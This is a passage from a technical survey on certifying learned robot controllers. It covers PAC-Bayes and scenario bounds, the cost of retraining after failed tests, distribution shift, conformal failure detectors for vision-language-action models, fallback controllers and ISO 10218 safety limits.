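| All settings of the 5-billion-parameter model | Vacuous | 5.5 trillion |

A bound is vacuous if it rules nothing out, as when it says only that the failure rate is at most 100%. More data can fix this in principle. At 0.01 seconds per simulated run, 4.6 million runs would take about 13 hours, but 5.5 trillion would take more than 1,700 years.

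### Parameters in the scenario approach

The scenario formula N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) depends on the number of parameters, d, instead of the number of bits. With ε = 1% and β = one in a million, it requires about 4,800 samples for 10 parameters and 200 million for a million parameters. The exact theorem reduces the 200 million to roughly 100 million, which is still far more than most designers can collect.

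Neural networks also violate the formula's assumption of convexity. Consider a controller with two ReLU units:

u = v₁ReLU(w₁x) + v₂ReLU(w₂x)

If w₁ and v₁ are 1 and w₂ and v₂ are −1, then u = x. Swapping the two units changes all four parameters but leaves the controller the same. Halfway between these two settings, every parameter is zero, so u = 0 for every x. A constraint that both settings satisfy can therefore fail between them. Any network with interchangeable hidden units has this symmetry, so the sample sizes above do not apply to it, even as pessimistic estimates.

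Berger and Jungers (2025), in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, studied what can replace convexity. They consider procedures that always return a decision satisfying every sampled constraint. A procedure is PAC (probably approximately correct) if, for any ε and β, some number of samples is enough whatever distribution the constraints come from. Three properties bear on this:

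- **Finite VC dimension.** A set of constraints is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some available decision satisfies the first group and violates the second. The VC dimension is the size of the largest shattered set.
- **Compression.** Some fixed number of the sampled constraints is always enough to reconstruct the decision.
- **Finite dVC dimension.** This is the size of the largest set of constraints that the procedure can only memorise. Whichever of them it samples, its decision satisfies those and violates all the others in the set.

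| Property | Enough to make a procedure PAC? | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Finite VC dimension | Yes | No |
| Compression | Yes | No |
| Finite dVC dimension | No | Yes |

Berger and Jungers proved the negative answers with counterexamples. One is a convex problem with two parameters, which is PAC by the classical theorem although its VC dimension is infinite. In another, each constraint forbids one whole number, and the procedure returns one more than the sum of the forbidden numbers it sampled. No fixed number of samples determines that sum, so the procedure has no compression. It is still PAC because each answer can violate only one constraint, and a large sample would almost certainly have included that constraint if it were common.

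The dVC condition is necessary because without it a procedure may only memorise the constraints it samples, however large the set they are drawn from. If the set contains 2N equally likely constraints, a sample of N covers at most half of them, so the decision violates a newly drawn constraint at least half the time. Increasing N doesn't help, because the same problem arises with a larger set.

Berger and Jungers apply these results to a robot that has to get past a barrier whose angle varies at random. If the robot takes the shortest path of any shape that avoids the sampled barriers, the dVC dimension is infinite and no sample size guarantees a low risk. If it takes the shortest parabola, a single barrier that the parabola touches determines the path, so a sample of N barriers can produce only about N different parabolas. The union bound over these parabolas then shows that about 1,160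 samples are enough to limit the risk to 1% with 99% confidence. Restricting the shape of the path thus allows a guarantee in advance, but a designer who prefers the unrestricted path can still certify a particular one with a fresh test.

### Larger families in the PAC-Bayes robot study

Besides their list of 50 steering rules, Majumdar and colleagues used a second family in which they trained the weights for the 20 sensor rays, requiring only that the left and right sides mirror each other. This left ten parameters. The prior was a normal distribution centred on a rule of the form used in the list. The table compares the two families with 100 training environments at 99% confidence.

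| Family | Bound on average cost | Estimated true cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 rules | 0.178 | 0.087 |
| Ten free weights | 0.224 | 0.075 |

The controllers from the larger family crashed less often but had a weaker certificate, so a designer who compared only the certificates would choose the smaller family.

Majumdar and colleagues' largest policy family was a neural network for grasping. A simulated arm used a depth image of an object to choose a position and wrist angle for its gripper. The image passed through a frozen network that other researchers had trained on photographs, then through three layers that Majumdar and colleagues trained. Their prior favoured grasps near the object's centre. With 2,000 training objects, they guaranteed an average success rate of at least 70.6% on new objects from the same source, at 99% confidence. The measured rate on 1,000 unseen objects was 82.0%.

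The same network trained without the PAC-Bayes penalty had a success rate of about 78.0%, so the penalty may also have reduced overfitting. However, the comparison included only one trained controller of each kind.

Part of the 11-point gap between the guarantee and the measurement comes from random sampling rather than the size of the network. The posterior is a distribution over infinitely many controllers, so Majumdar and colleagues had to estimate its average training cost from random draws. They used 30,000 draws for the steering weights but only 1,000 for grasping. At a failure rate near 18%, 1,000 draws add about 5 percentage points to the bound, while 30,000 would add about 1. A bound based only on a fresh test would have been tighter still, since 820 successes on 1,000 unseen objects support a success rate of at least about 79% at the same confidence.

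### Why a large family can have a small penalty

The frozen image network has millions of parameters, but they added nothing to the penalty because Majumdar and colleagues fixed them before seeing the training objects. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues more generally that PAC-Bayes bounds depend on which members of a family the prior makes likely, not on how many members there are.

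The divergence between two normal distributions shows how this works. If the prior and the posterior have the same spread σ in every weight, then

KL = (sum of the squared changes in the weights)/2σ²

The number of weights does not appear explicitly in the PAC-Bayes bound. If training moves each of a million weights by 0.001σ, the divergence is 0.5. With 1,000 environments and no failures, the bound on the failure rate is then 0.92% at 99% confidence. If training moves each weight by 0.1σ, the divergence is 5,000 and the bound exceeds 99%. Both controllers come from the same family, but the second controller's weights contain far more information from the training data.

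The designer therefore needs a good starting point, and has to choose it without using the certifying environments. A randomly initialised network usually has to change a lot before it does anything useful, but a pretrained model may need only a small change, provided its training data did not include those environments.

A designer could leave the model's parameters alone and choose from a list of 1,000 instructions. If the robot completed 1,000 runs without a failure under the chosen instruction, the union bound would be 1.15%, whether the model had a thousand parameters or 552 billion. The list has to be fixed in advance, because choosing freely among the 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 would raise the bound to about 23%. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that, for language models, the space of all prompts is so large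 that bounds can be vacuous unless the prior favours some prompts over others.

A policy with few adjustable parameters can still overfit. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes an experiment that kept π0.5, a vision-language-action model, frozen and trained only a soft prompt (a set of numbers added to the model's input) on ten demonstrations per task. The prompt helped where the frozen model was weak, but it made performance worse where the model was already competent, because it replaced good behaviour with behaviour overfitted to the ten demonstrations.

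### Bounds for large models

For controllers described in b bits, a common form of the PAC-Bayes bound is

true failure rate ≤ training failure rate + √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/2N]

The margin reaches 100 percentage points when the controller's description takes about 2.9 bits per environment. To keep the margin below 10 points, the description can use only about one bit for every 35 environments. With 1,000 environments and 99% confidence, the limit is 22 bits, enough to specify one controller out of about 4 million.

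Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, got useful bounds for a language model with 4 billion parameters by describing only how training had changed it. They first trained a teacher by adding an ordinary adapter, a relatively small set of weights, to the frozen model. They then trained a student with a much smaller adapter to imitate the teacher, and rounded each weight in the student's adapter to one of five levels. The bound depends only on the student's final description, so they could search a much larger family when training the teacher without adding to the penalty.

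They tested this on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. In all four areas, the accuracy guaranteed at 95% confidence was 6–11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy but above the untuned model's. Ordinary adapters on the same model gave vacuous bounds. By their formula, gaps of this size imply that the student's changes took only a few thousand bits to describe.

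This required between about 440,000 and 2.5 million training tasks. With 1,000 tasks, the same adapter would have a margin of over 100 points. Zhu and colleagues note that the penalty for description length disappears if the model was chosen without using the data. For instance, a fresh test on 4,096 tasks would have a margin of about 2 points.

A model can have a short description even when it learns all its parameters from scratch. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model by recording how to repeat its training. A student model generates candidate texts, a stronger teacher selects some of them, and the student trains on the selection. Anyone with the student's starting parameters and the list of selections can reproduce the finished student. The list is short because recording a selection takes few bits when the two models' predictions are similar.

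Qiu and colleagues found that, at equal accuracy, larger language models had shorter descriptions than smaller ones. When they gave each model 20 training tokens per parameter, the description took roughly one bit per parameter, and the bound improved as the models grew. These results are the best evidence that a larger model need not be more complex, but they concern text prediction, where every document supplies thousands of examples. A robot controller with 5 billion parameters and one bit per parameter would need about 170 billion independent environments to keep the margin below 10 percentage points.

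Many published bounds apply only to an altered version of the model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists several that cover only networks with random weights, and one for the language model LLaMA 2 that covers a version with its parameters rounded to two bits. The guarantee for requential coding likewise applies to the student, not to a model already trained in the usual way. A robot would have to run the model that the bound covers for the certificate to apply.

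Robotics has less evidence of this kind. Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues (*PAC-DP*, 2026) used a PAC-Bayes penalty to train diffusion policies, which produce a movement by gradually removing noise from random numbers. They centred the prior on random weights and multiplied the divergence from it by between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶. On five of their six simulated tasks, factors above 10⁻⁵ made the controllers worse by keeping them too close to the prior. Scaling down the divergence invalidates the bound, and Yeganegi and colleagues report no certificate for the success rate.

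The formula behind the penalty would bound the error in predicting noise, not the robot's failure rate. With 200 demonstrations and fixed settings, the penalty reduced prediction error on all five tasks. The success rate rose from 40.1% to 73.8% on the hardest task, hanging a tool, but fell from 76.1% to 70.1% on a two-arm task.

Long runs can also make a bound vacuous. Zitouni and colleagues point out that earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning became useless when rewards far in the future mattered, a problem that a smaller family would not have solved.

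### Retraining after a failed check

A policy family can grow without anyone deciding to enlarge it. If a designer retrains a controller after each failed test, every new version adds a candidate that could pass by luck, even if the designer deletes the earlier versions and reports only the last.

The designer can allow for this by dividing δ among the attempts. If there will be at most ten, each gets δ/10. To bound the failure rate at 1% with 99% confidence, each attempt then needs 691 failure-free runs in new environments, instead of 461 for a single attempt. If the number of attempts is unknown, each can get a smaller share than the one before, as in Alamo and colleagues' method.

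In *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) split δ in a similar way when they certify walking controllers. They divide the test rollouts into T portions, use the result from each portion as the prior for the next, and give each of the T bounds δ/T.

A manufacturer can limit the chance of a false certificate over a product's whole life. Weekly updates for five years produce 260 controllers. If each has a 1% chance of a false certificate, two or three false certificates are possible even if the manufacturer does everything correctly. To keep the chance of any false certificate among the 260 below 1%, each update needs 1,017 clean runs instead of 461.

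Reusing the same test environments can weaken the guarantee much more, depending on what the designer learns from each failed test. The table gives the bound at 99% confidence for a controller that finally passes 1,000 runs.

| What the designer learns from a failed test | Failed tests before the pass | Possible controllers | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the controller failed | 9 | 10 | 0.69% |
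| How many runs failed | 9 | About 10²⁷ | 6.7% |
| Which runs failed | 1 | About 10³⁰¹ | 70% |

In the first case, there are only ten candidates, because the designer could have written down beforehand which controller to try after each failure. In the second, each new controller may depend on a number between 1 and 1,000, so the possibilities multiply with every test. In the third, the designer can train on the failures, so the environments no longer provide a fresh test. These are worst-case bounds, because a real designer would not respond differently to every possible result, but the designer can claim a smaller number only if the responses were fixed in advance.

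If a bound covers every member of a family at once, choosing among them needs no separate correction. Zhu and colleagues, for example, tried three learning rates and kept the best, which their bound allows. But a designer who changes the prior or the family after seeing a bound they dislike is making another attempt, which does need a correction. Allowing for ten possible priors in advance adds only 0.23 percentage points to the bound with 1,000 environments and no failures.

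### When the family is too small

If every controller in a family fails in at least 8% of environments, no amount of data can give a valid bound below 8%. The 50 steering rules seem to have come close to such a limit. Using 10,000 training environments instead of 100 hardly improved them, while the ten-weight family did better with only 100.

Zhu and colleagues found that their restricted students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. In three of the four areas, imitation and rounding lost 6–11 percentage points, about as much as the statistical margin for new tasks. Using a smaller model did not solve the problem, since a 2-billion-parameter model with an ordinary small adapter had guaranteed accuracies below what it had achieved before tuning. Searching a large family first helped. When they trained the small adapter directly, without a teacher, the guaranteed accuracy was 15% lower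 on average.

A designer who doesn't know how large the family should be can prepare several and divide δ among them. Suppose there are three lists, of 50, a million and a trillion controllers, each with a third of δ. If no controller in the first list gets through all 1,000 environments but one in the second does, the bound is 1.95%, compared with 1.84% if the designer had considered only the second list. If no list has a good enough controller, the designer needs a fourth list, and either new environments or a share of δ kept in reserve.

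## What happens to the guarantees when the environment changes

A statistical certificate assumes that the robot will meet environments like the ones it was tested in. A proof assumes that the robot and its surroundings behave as the model describes. Either assumption can become false within a month after the designer issues the certificate. Distribution shift is any difference between the environments a certificate is based on and those the robot meets. The table lists four kinds.

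| Change | Example | Limit on each command | Proof about the closed loop | Statistical bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New proportions of familiar environments | More deliveries go through crowded corridors | Holds | Holds | May fail |
| A kind of environment nobody sampled | The robot meets its first glass door | Holds | Holds if the model covers it | May fail |
| Physics that differ from the model or simulator | The floor is wet | Holds | May fail outside the assumed range | May fail |
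| People or machines that adapt to the robot | Visitors learn that the robot always gives way | Holds | Holds if it covers their worst behaviour | May fail again after each adaptation |

The limit on commands holds only if the clip acts on the physical command, since an action clipped earlier can still exceed the limit if it is decoded wrongly.

### New proportions

Suppose a hospital robot fails in 0.1% of deliveries through quiet corridors and 4% of those through crowded ones. If 90% of the test deliveries use quiet corridors, the overall failure rate is 0.49%. If the hospital then moves the robot to the day shift, where half the deliveries use crowded corridors, the overall rate rises to 2.05%, even though the controller and its failure rate in each type of corridor stay the same.

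A designer can prepare for a change in the mix of environments by bounding the failure rate separately for each kind. The designer can then combine the bounds in any new proportions, and the largest bound covers every mixture. This takes more testing, because each kind needs its own runs and its own share of δ.

### Kinds of environment nobody sampled

Separate records are no help with a kind of environment that was missing from the tests. A more general bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If every rollout has a cost between 0 and 1, then

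average cost in new environments ≤ average cost in old environments + total variation distance

The distance is also the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. At worst, this share moves from environments with cost 0 to environments with cost 1, so the average cost cannot rise by more than the share.

Suppose a certificate limits the failure rate to 0.5%, but 5% of deployments are in a kind of environment that the designer never sampled, while the rest follow the old distribution. The distance between the old and new distributions is then at most 5%, so the failure rate could be as high as about 5.5%. The exact limit is 0.95 × 0.5% + 5%, or 5.475%. For a robot that makes 100 deliveries a day, the limit rises from an average of one failure every two days to more than five a day. Ten times as many failure-free runs in the old environments would reduce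 the certified rate to 0.05%, but would reduce the limit after the shift only to about 5.05%.

The bound can be very loose. In the hospital example, the share of crowded corridors rose from 10% to 50%, so the distance is 40% and the bound is about 40.5%, compared with an actual rate of 2.05%. The bound also handles small changes in physics poorly. If the floor's friction is 0.60 in every simulated run and 0.59 in every real one, the two distributions have no environment in common, so the distance is 100% and the bound allows any rate.

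*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) applies the same inequality to machine-learning predictions and notes that estimating the distance is impractical without knowing the two distributions' probability densities. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) reduces the loss by giving less weight to data likely to differ most from the new case, such as old measurements from a slowly drifting system, but the designer still has to judge which data those are.

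### What an allowance for shift costs

Majumdar and colleagues extended their PAC-Bayes bound to environments from a different source. They measure the shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and let the designer set a limit B on it. If c is the certified bound in the old environments, the robust bound is the largest c′ for which

c′ ln(c′/c) + (1 − c′) ln((1 − c′)/(1 − c)) ≤ B

The left-hand side is the divergence between two crash distributions with rates c′ and c. It cannot exceed the divergence between the environments, because knowing only whether the robot crashed gives less information than knowing the whole environment.

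They tested this with the simulated wheeled robot. All the cylinders in an environment had the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 m. Small radii were more common in the training environments, while every radius was equally likely in the new ones. This raised the average radius by 11 cm, or 41% of the robot's own radius, and gave a divergence of 0.0819. The last column of the table shows the ordinary bound for controllers trained on the same number of environments from the new source.

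| Training environments | Ordinary bound, old source | Robust bound, new source | Estimated true cost, new source | Ordinary bound after training on the new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.107 | 0.276 | 0.081 | 0.170 |
| 1,000 | 0.089 | 0.238 | 0.080 | 0.138 |
| 5,000 | 0.070 | 0.197 | 0.082 | 0.110 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.185 | 0.080 | 0.096 |

With 5,000 environments, the robust bound of 0.197 was valid but more than twice the true cost of 0.082. The ordinary bound of 0.070 would almost certainly have been false in the new environments, since even controllers trained there had costs of about 0.08. With only 500 environments, the ordinary bound happened to be loose enough to hold after the shift, but collecting more of the old environments removed that slack.

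More data from the old environments cannot remove the allowance for shift, because it contains no information about how different the new environments will be. Even if the designer knew the true cost in the old environments exactly (about 0.055), the formula would still give a robust bound of about 0.17. Sampling the new environments helps much more. In the table, 500 new environments give a tighter bound (0.170) than 10,000 old ones with the allowance (0.185).

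Majumdar and colleagues could calculate the divergence because they had written both distributions. A designer about to deploy a robot cannot calculate it, because it depends on environments the robot has not encountered yet. Early deployments give some evidence, but if 1% of deployments are in a new kind of environment, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 will include none of them. The divergence is infinite if the new source contains any kind of environment that the old one could never produce, so no choice of B would cover the example with 5% unsampled environments, although the total variation bound does.

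### Physics that differ from the model

A mathematically correct proof can still be wrong about a real robot. In the earlier barrier function example, a robot that started at 2 m/s and 2.5 m from an obstacle was guaranteed to stop in time if it braked at 1 m/s² or harder. On a wet floor that halves its braking to 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 m to stop and hits the obstacle at about 1.2 m/s.

The designer can instead prove the property for a range of conditions. In *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021) train a function that certifies both stability and safety. At each state, there must be one command that makes the function fall fast enough at all the extreme values of the uncertain parameters, such as the smallest and largest friction. The method requires equations that depend linearly on these parameters, so a command that works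 at the extremes also works for every value in between. The certificate gives no guarantee outside that range.

Dawson and colleagues report safety rates for five tasks, simulated with parameters drawn from within the range. The robot stayed safe in every run on four of the tasks and in 83% of runs on the fifth, in which a quadrotor flew among obstacles in a vertical plane. Training enforced the conditions only at sampled states, and small violations remained elsewhere. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that good results in simulation do not replace rigorous verification.

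A proof that covers a wider range of conditions also makes the robot more cautious. Braking at 1 m/s² on a dry floor, it can stop within 2.5 m from about 2.2 m/s. If the proof has to cover a wet floor too, the robot can go no faster than about 1.6 m/s, even when the floor is dry.

Robust policy families can combine a proof that covers some changes with a statistical bound that covers others. *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries* (2021) uses a library of manoeuvres, each with a calculated region, or funnel, that contains the robot's path under any disturbance, such as wind, in a stated set. A PAC-Bayes bound limits the average cost in new obstacle courses. The wind can change in any way within the stated set without affecting the certificate, but a change in the distribution of obstacle courses can still invalidate it.

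To choose the range, the designer needs to know how wrong the model may be. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) trains a network to bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator at every state, not just the sampled ones. The designer can then treat this difference as a disturbance and use existing tools to design a controller for the simple model. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a version for simulators with random behaviour, in which the bound holds with a stated confidence. Both methods measure the gap to a simulator, so the designer must separately bound any difference between the simulator and the physical robot.

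### From a certified region to hardware

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, tested how well controllers certified in simulation work on hardware. Their method looks for the largest region of starting states that a controller can handle:

1. A linear controller and an approximate model of the robot give a small starting region, shaped like an ellipsoid, with a mathematical proof of stability for that model.
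2. A neural network trains on a set of simulated scenarios that start in the region. The training algorithm makes random changes to the weights and moves them in the directions that score better.
3. The trained controller goes through the same loop as in Cao and colleagues' work, with tests in new random scenarios and retraining on any that it fails.
4. If it passes, the region grows along one of its axes and the loop repeats. If no controller passes in the larger region, the method returns to the last successful one and tries another axis.

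The search ends when no axis can grow further. With 99% confidence, the final controller breaks a limit or falls below its performance level in at most 1% of simulated scenarios from the final region. Curcio and colleagues do not describe dividing δ among the attempts, so the 99% applies to a single test rather than the whole search.

The final region was 6.14 times as large as the starting region for a cart that balances a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. The cart has four state variables and the quadrotor has 12, so if these figures are ratios of volume, which the method maximizes, both regions grew by an average of about 57% along each axis. The guarantee for the starting region is a proof for an approximate model, while the guarantee for the larger region is a statistical bound for runs of limited length in a more detailed simulator. Four kinds of controller trained by ordinary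 reinforcement learning failed the same test, breaking a limit in 7–20% of the cart scenarios and 15–54% of the quadrotor scenarios in the larger regions.

The certificate also depends on the distribution of starting states in the tests. These are drawn uniformly from a 12-dimensional ellipsoid, and the central region half as wide has only 1/4,096 of the volume. A 1% bound on the failure rate therefore does not by itself rule out a controller that fails from every starting state in that region, where a real drone might usually start. Such failures are unlikely here, because a successful run from further out should end near the centre, but the example shows how much the failure rate can depend on how often the drone starts in each region.

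Curcio and colleagues compared the linear controller on the real cart with two networks, one of which had trained with noise in its readings and commands. They started the cart 10, 20 and 28 cm from its target, with and without a powerful fan blowing at it. The noise-trained network settled in less than two seconds in all six conditions. The other network took at least 14 seconds, and the linear controller took about 19 or 20 seconds in all but one condition.

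On the real quadrotor, the noise-trained network followed its waypoints most accurately, in still air and with the fan on. The other network flew faster but less smoothly. The linear controller was slower and failed when the fan was on, although it was the only controller whose region had a mathematical proof.

Curcio and colleagues also tried the controllers from the first stage of the search, which had passed the same test in the smaller starting region. On the real cart, the one trained without noise failed to balance the pole. In a more detailed quadrotor simulator from the drone's manufacturer, neither first-stage controller completed the course. All these controllers had certificates with the same two percentages, which therefore could not predict which ones would work. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the certified region is a useful sign of readiness. This is plausible,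 but the controllers with larger regions had also trained for longer, and the comparison covers only two systems.

The certificate does not bound the failure rate on hardware, because the simulated scenarios did not include the real motors, the real air or the fan. The hardware trials do not bound it either, because the six cart conditions were not random draws. Even if they had been, six runs without a failure would show only that the failure rate is at most 54% at 99% confidence. Curcio and colleagues name a closer link between statistical verification and guarantees for real robots as future work.

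*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) calculates the safety bound from data collected in the environment where the controller will work, so a poor simulator increases the amount of real data needed but does not invalidate the bound. The bound is valid for any amount of data, so the designer can check it as data arrive and approve a controller as soon as the controller passes. The guarantee also covers an unlimited sequence of updates.

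### People and machines that adapt

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot models, distinguishes static shifts, which experimenters set up before a run, from runtime interventions, whose timing and form depend on what has already happened in the run. People can cause both kinds of change. A visitor may step aside when the robot approaches, but a few weeks later may walk straight in front of it, having learned that it always stops.

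When visitors change their behaviour in response to the robot, this undermines the assumption that environments come from a source that does not depend on the controller. Recorded pedestrians in a simulator walk the same way whatever the robot does, so a test with them misses the change. Testing with real visitors helps, but they may form different habits around an updated controller that stops less readily, which would make the new test out of date.

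Changing the controller can cause a shift even without people, because the robot then visits different states. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) handles this by adding an offset to a safety threshold calibrated with the previous controller. The offset is valid if the designer knows how much the new controller could worsen the relevant score from the same starting state. For a robot among people, the designer would also need a limit on how much the people's behaviour could change.

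A worst-case proof does not depend on predictions of people's habits. Mitsch and colleagues' distance rule allows obstacles to move in any way up to a maximum speed V, so the guarantee still holds if people change how they move within that limit. But they can still prevent the robot from doing its job. If visitors keep crossing its path, the robot may stay safe but stand still all day.

### Noticing that conditions have changed

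Designers don't know the size of a shift in advance, but they can try to detect it after deployment. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) treat a violated performance bound as evidence of a shift. They train a controller with a PAC-Bayes bound, record its costs in new environments, and calculate how unlikely those costs would be if the bound still held.

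Suppose the bound on the failure rate is 5% and the robot fails in four of its first ten deployments. If the bound held, the chance of at least four failures would be about 0.1%, so a shift in the environment is a much better explanation. To limit false alarms, the designer must also allow for the probability δ that the original bound was wrong. A second test checks for evidence that the average cost has not risen. If neither test settles the question, the detector reports the result as inconclusive.

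This method ignores changes that don't affect the robot's performance. New wallpaper that makes every camera image look unfamiliar raises no alarm if the robot performs as well as before. In experiments with a real drone and gripper, Farid and colleagues detected harmful changes, such as wind or unfamiliar objects, within a few trials.

Small changes take much longer to detect. If the failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the designer needs roughly 300 trials for a 90% chance of noticing, with a 1% chance of a false alarm. The robot also has to perform badly before the detector can respond. For a drone, the designer can reduce this problem by basing the cost function on how close the drone came to an obstacle, so that near misses count as evidence before a crash. Once the detector finds a shift, Farid and colleagues suggest switching to a very cautious controller, stopping work or retraining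 on the new environments.

### Failure detectors for VLA models

A detector that raises an alarm during a run could stop the robot before it fails. Several researchers set the alarm threshold with conformal prediction, which uses the ranks of past scores. Suppose the designer has risk scores from 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the fifth highest. If the next successful run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. This argument fails if conditions change and scores tend to be higher or lower than before.

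In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) study this problem in vision-language-action models. Their detector is a small network that reads the model's internal signals at each step and estimates the risk of failure. To prepare it for new conditions, they rerun the robot with distracting objects, different backgrounds and reworded instructions, then use these runs to train the detector and set its threshold.

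The threshold comes from successful runs, so even without a shift, the conformal guarantee would limit false alarms but not missed failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues add that their method doesn't restore the guarantee under arbitrary shift. It did improve detection on a real arm, where the F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54 for the model π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 for a variant called π0-FAST. The F1 score is high if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are correct. But an alarm that always sounds would have scored 0.73 for π0, because the robot failed in more than half of the runs. That alarm would be useless, so the comparison partly reflects a weakness of the F1 score, but it also shows that 0.54 is too low to rely on.

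A robot can also decline to act. Some VLA systems generate several candidate actions and carry out the one that a program scores highest, even if all of them are dangerous. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) adds a network that predicts whether the chosen action will exceed a limit on contact force. The robot acts only if the predicted risk is below a conformal threshold. In simulation, this reduced violations from 8.6% of all decisions to 3.1% of decisions carried out, and the robot still acted in 80% of cases.

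Singh and colleagues set a target violation rate of at most 5% and tested whether it held when conditions changed. Three fairly mild changes, such as a different set of objects, kept the typical rate between 3.8% and 4.4%. A larger change, to the random noise the system adds to an action to generate candidates, broke the bound. The threshold had been calibrated for noise levels up to 0.20, and at 0.25 the violation rate rose to 8.7%. The robot also became less cautious, acting in 84% of cases compared with 78% in familiar conditions. Violation rates on three tasks left out of the predictor's training were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%.

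The guarantee itself also has a flaw. The theorem limits the share of executed actions that are unsafe, but the calibration rule limits only the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. If 5% of all decisions are both executed and unsafe, and the robot acts in 78% of cases, then 6.4% of executed actions are unsafe. The gap grows as the robot declines to act more often.

Using a separate threshold for each task made the results more even across tasks. With one threshold for all ten tasks, the worst task met the target in 71% of repeated data splits. With separate thresholds, every task met it in at least 93%. Separate thresholds also protect against changes in how often each task comes up, but they do not help with uncalibrated tasks.

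In these experiments, disagreement among the candidates mostly reflected how much noise the system had added, with a correlation of 0.98. It had almost no correlation with violations, so it did not work as a simpler warning sign.

### Falling back to a simpler controller

When a detector raises an alarm, a simpler controller can take over, perhaps to stop the robot or return it to a known position. A certificate for this fallback controller doesn't automatically cover the combined system. In the earlier example of an unstable robot with limited commands, a controller could bring the robot to rest from any state between −5 and 5, but if the alarm comes when the state is 6, no controller can bring it back.

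The fallback can also depend on the same wrong assumption as the main controller. For example, a wet floor lengthens the robot's stopping distance under both. A simple controller is not always more reliable, either. In Curcio and colleagues' experiment, the linear controller failed in the fan's wind, while the networks kept the robot flying.

The designer therefore has to certify the learned controller, the detector and the fallback together. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this by running the complete switching system from random starting states in the conditions of deployment. If the system fails in k of N runs, the probability that it stays safe has a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. This gives the same bound on the failure rate as an ordinary fresh test. Changing the fallback or the alarm threshold creates a different system,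 which needs another test. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) combines a learned controller with a fallback, and its tests also keep the components fixed and vary only the starting conditions.

A good fallback could greatly reduce the harm from unsampled environments. Suppose the learned controller fails in 60% of them, the detector catches 90% of these failures in time, and the fallback succeeds 95% of the time when it takes over. The failure rate in these environments falls to 60% × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 8.7%. If they make up 5% of deployments and the failure rate elsewhere is 0.5%, the overall rate is about 0.9% instead of 3.5%, ignoring the effects of false alarms. But the designer would have to measure the 60%, the 90% and the 95% in the unsampled environments. Until then, the only guaranteed limit is still about 5.5%.

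## What robot safety rules ask for and what these certificates can show

When a robot maker calls a product "certified", it usually means that an assessor has checked the product against published standards. The assessor mainly checks safety functions, such as a circuit that stops the arm when somebody opens a gate, and how often those functions fail. The assessor rarely examines the controller that chooses the robot's movements.

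### Limits on distance and force

ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the complete installation, including the gripper and whatever it holds. The 2025 edition incorporates ISO/TS 15066 (2016), a specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

One method in the standard is speed and separation monitoring, which stops the robot while a person is still far enough away. The smallest permitted distance is

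S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + D + C + Z

Here v_h is the speed at which the person approaches (1.6 m/s unless the installer measures it), and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot takes to stop after that, and D is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for a person's arm reaching past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions. Suppose a robot arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then takes 0.3 seconds and 15 cm to stop. If C and Z add up to 20 cm, a person approaching at 1.6 m/s has to be at least 1.09 m away. Mitsch and colleagues' distance rule for mobile robots has similar terms for reaction, braking and the approach of the obstacle.

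The other main method, power and force limiting, permits contact but limits its force. If the robot presses part of a person's body against something, the force may reach 65 N on the face and 140 N on the chest or hand, or twice that on the chest or hand in a brief impact. Installers usually measure the force at places where the programmed path could trap someone. A learned controller has no fixed path, so installers have to look for the worst contact that the speed and force limits allow.

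A typical installation enforces such limits with a separate safety function. A sensor detects the person, a safety processor compares the distance with the limit, and a relay cuts the motors' power if the person is too close. A neural network of any size can do the robot's work, because nobody makes a safety claim for it. Industry therefore already uses a restricted policy family, which consists of every controller followed by the same safety function. The safety function helps only with hazards it can detect, so it will not stop a robot from handing over the wrong medicine.

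### How rarely a safety function may fail

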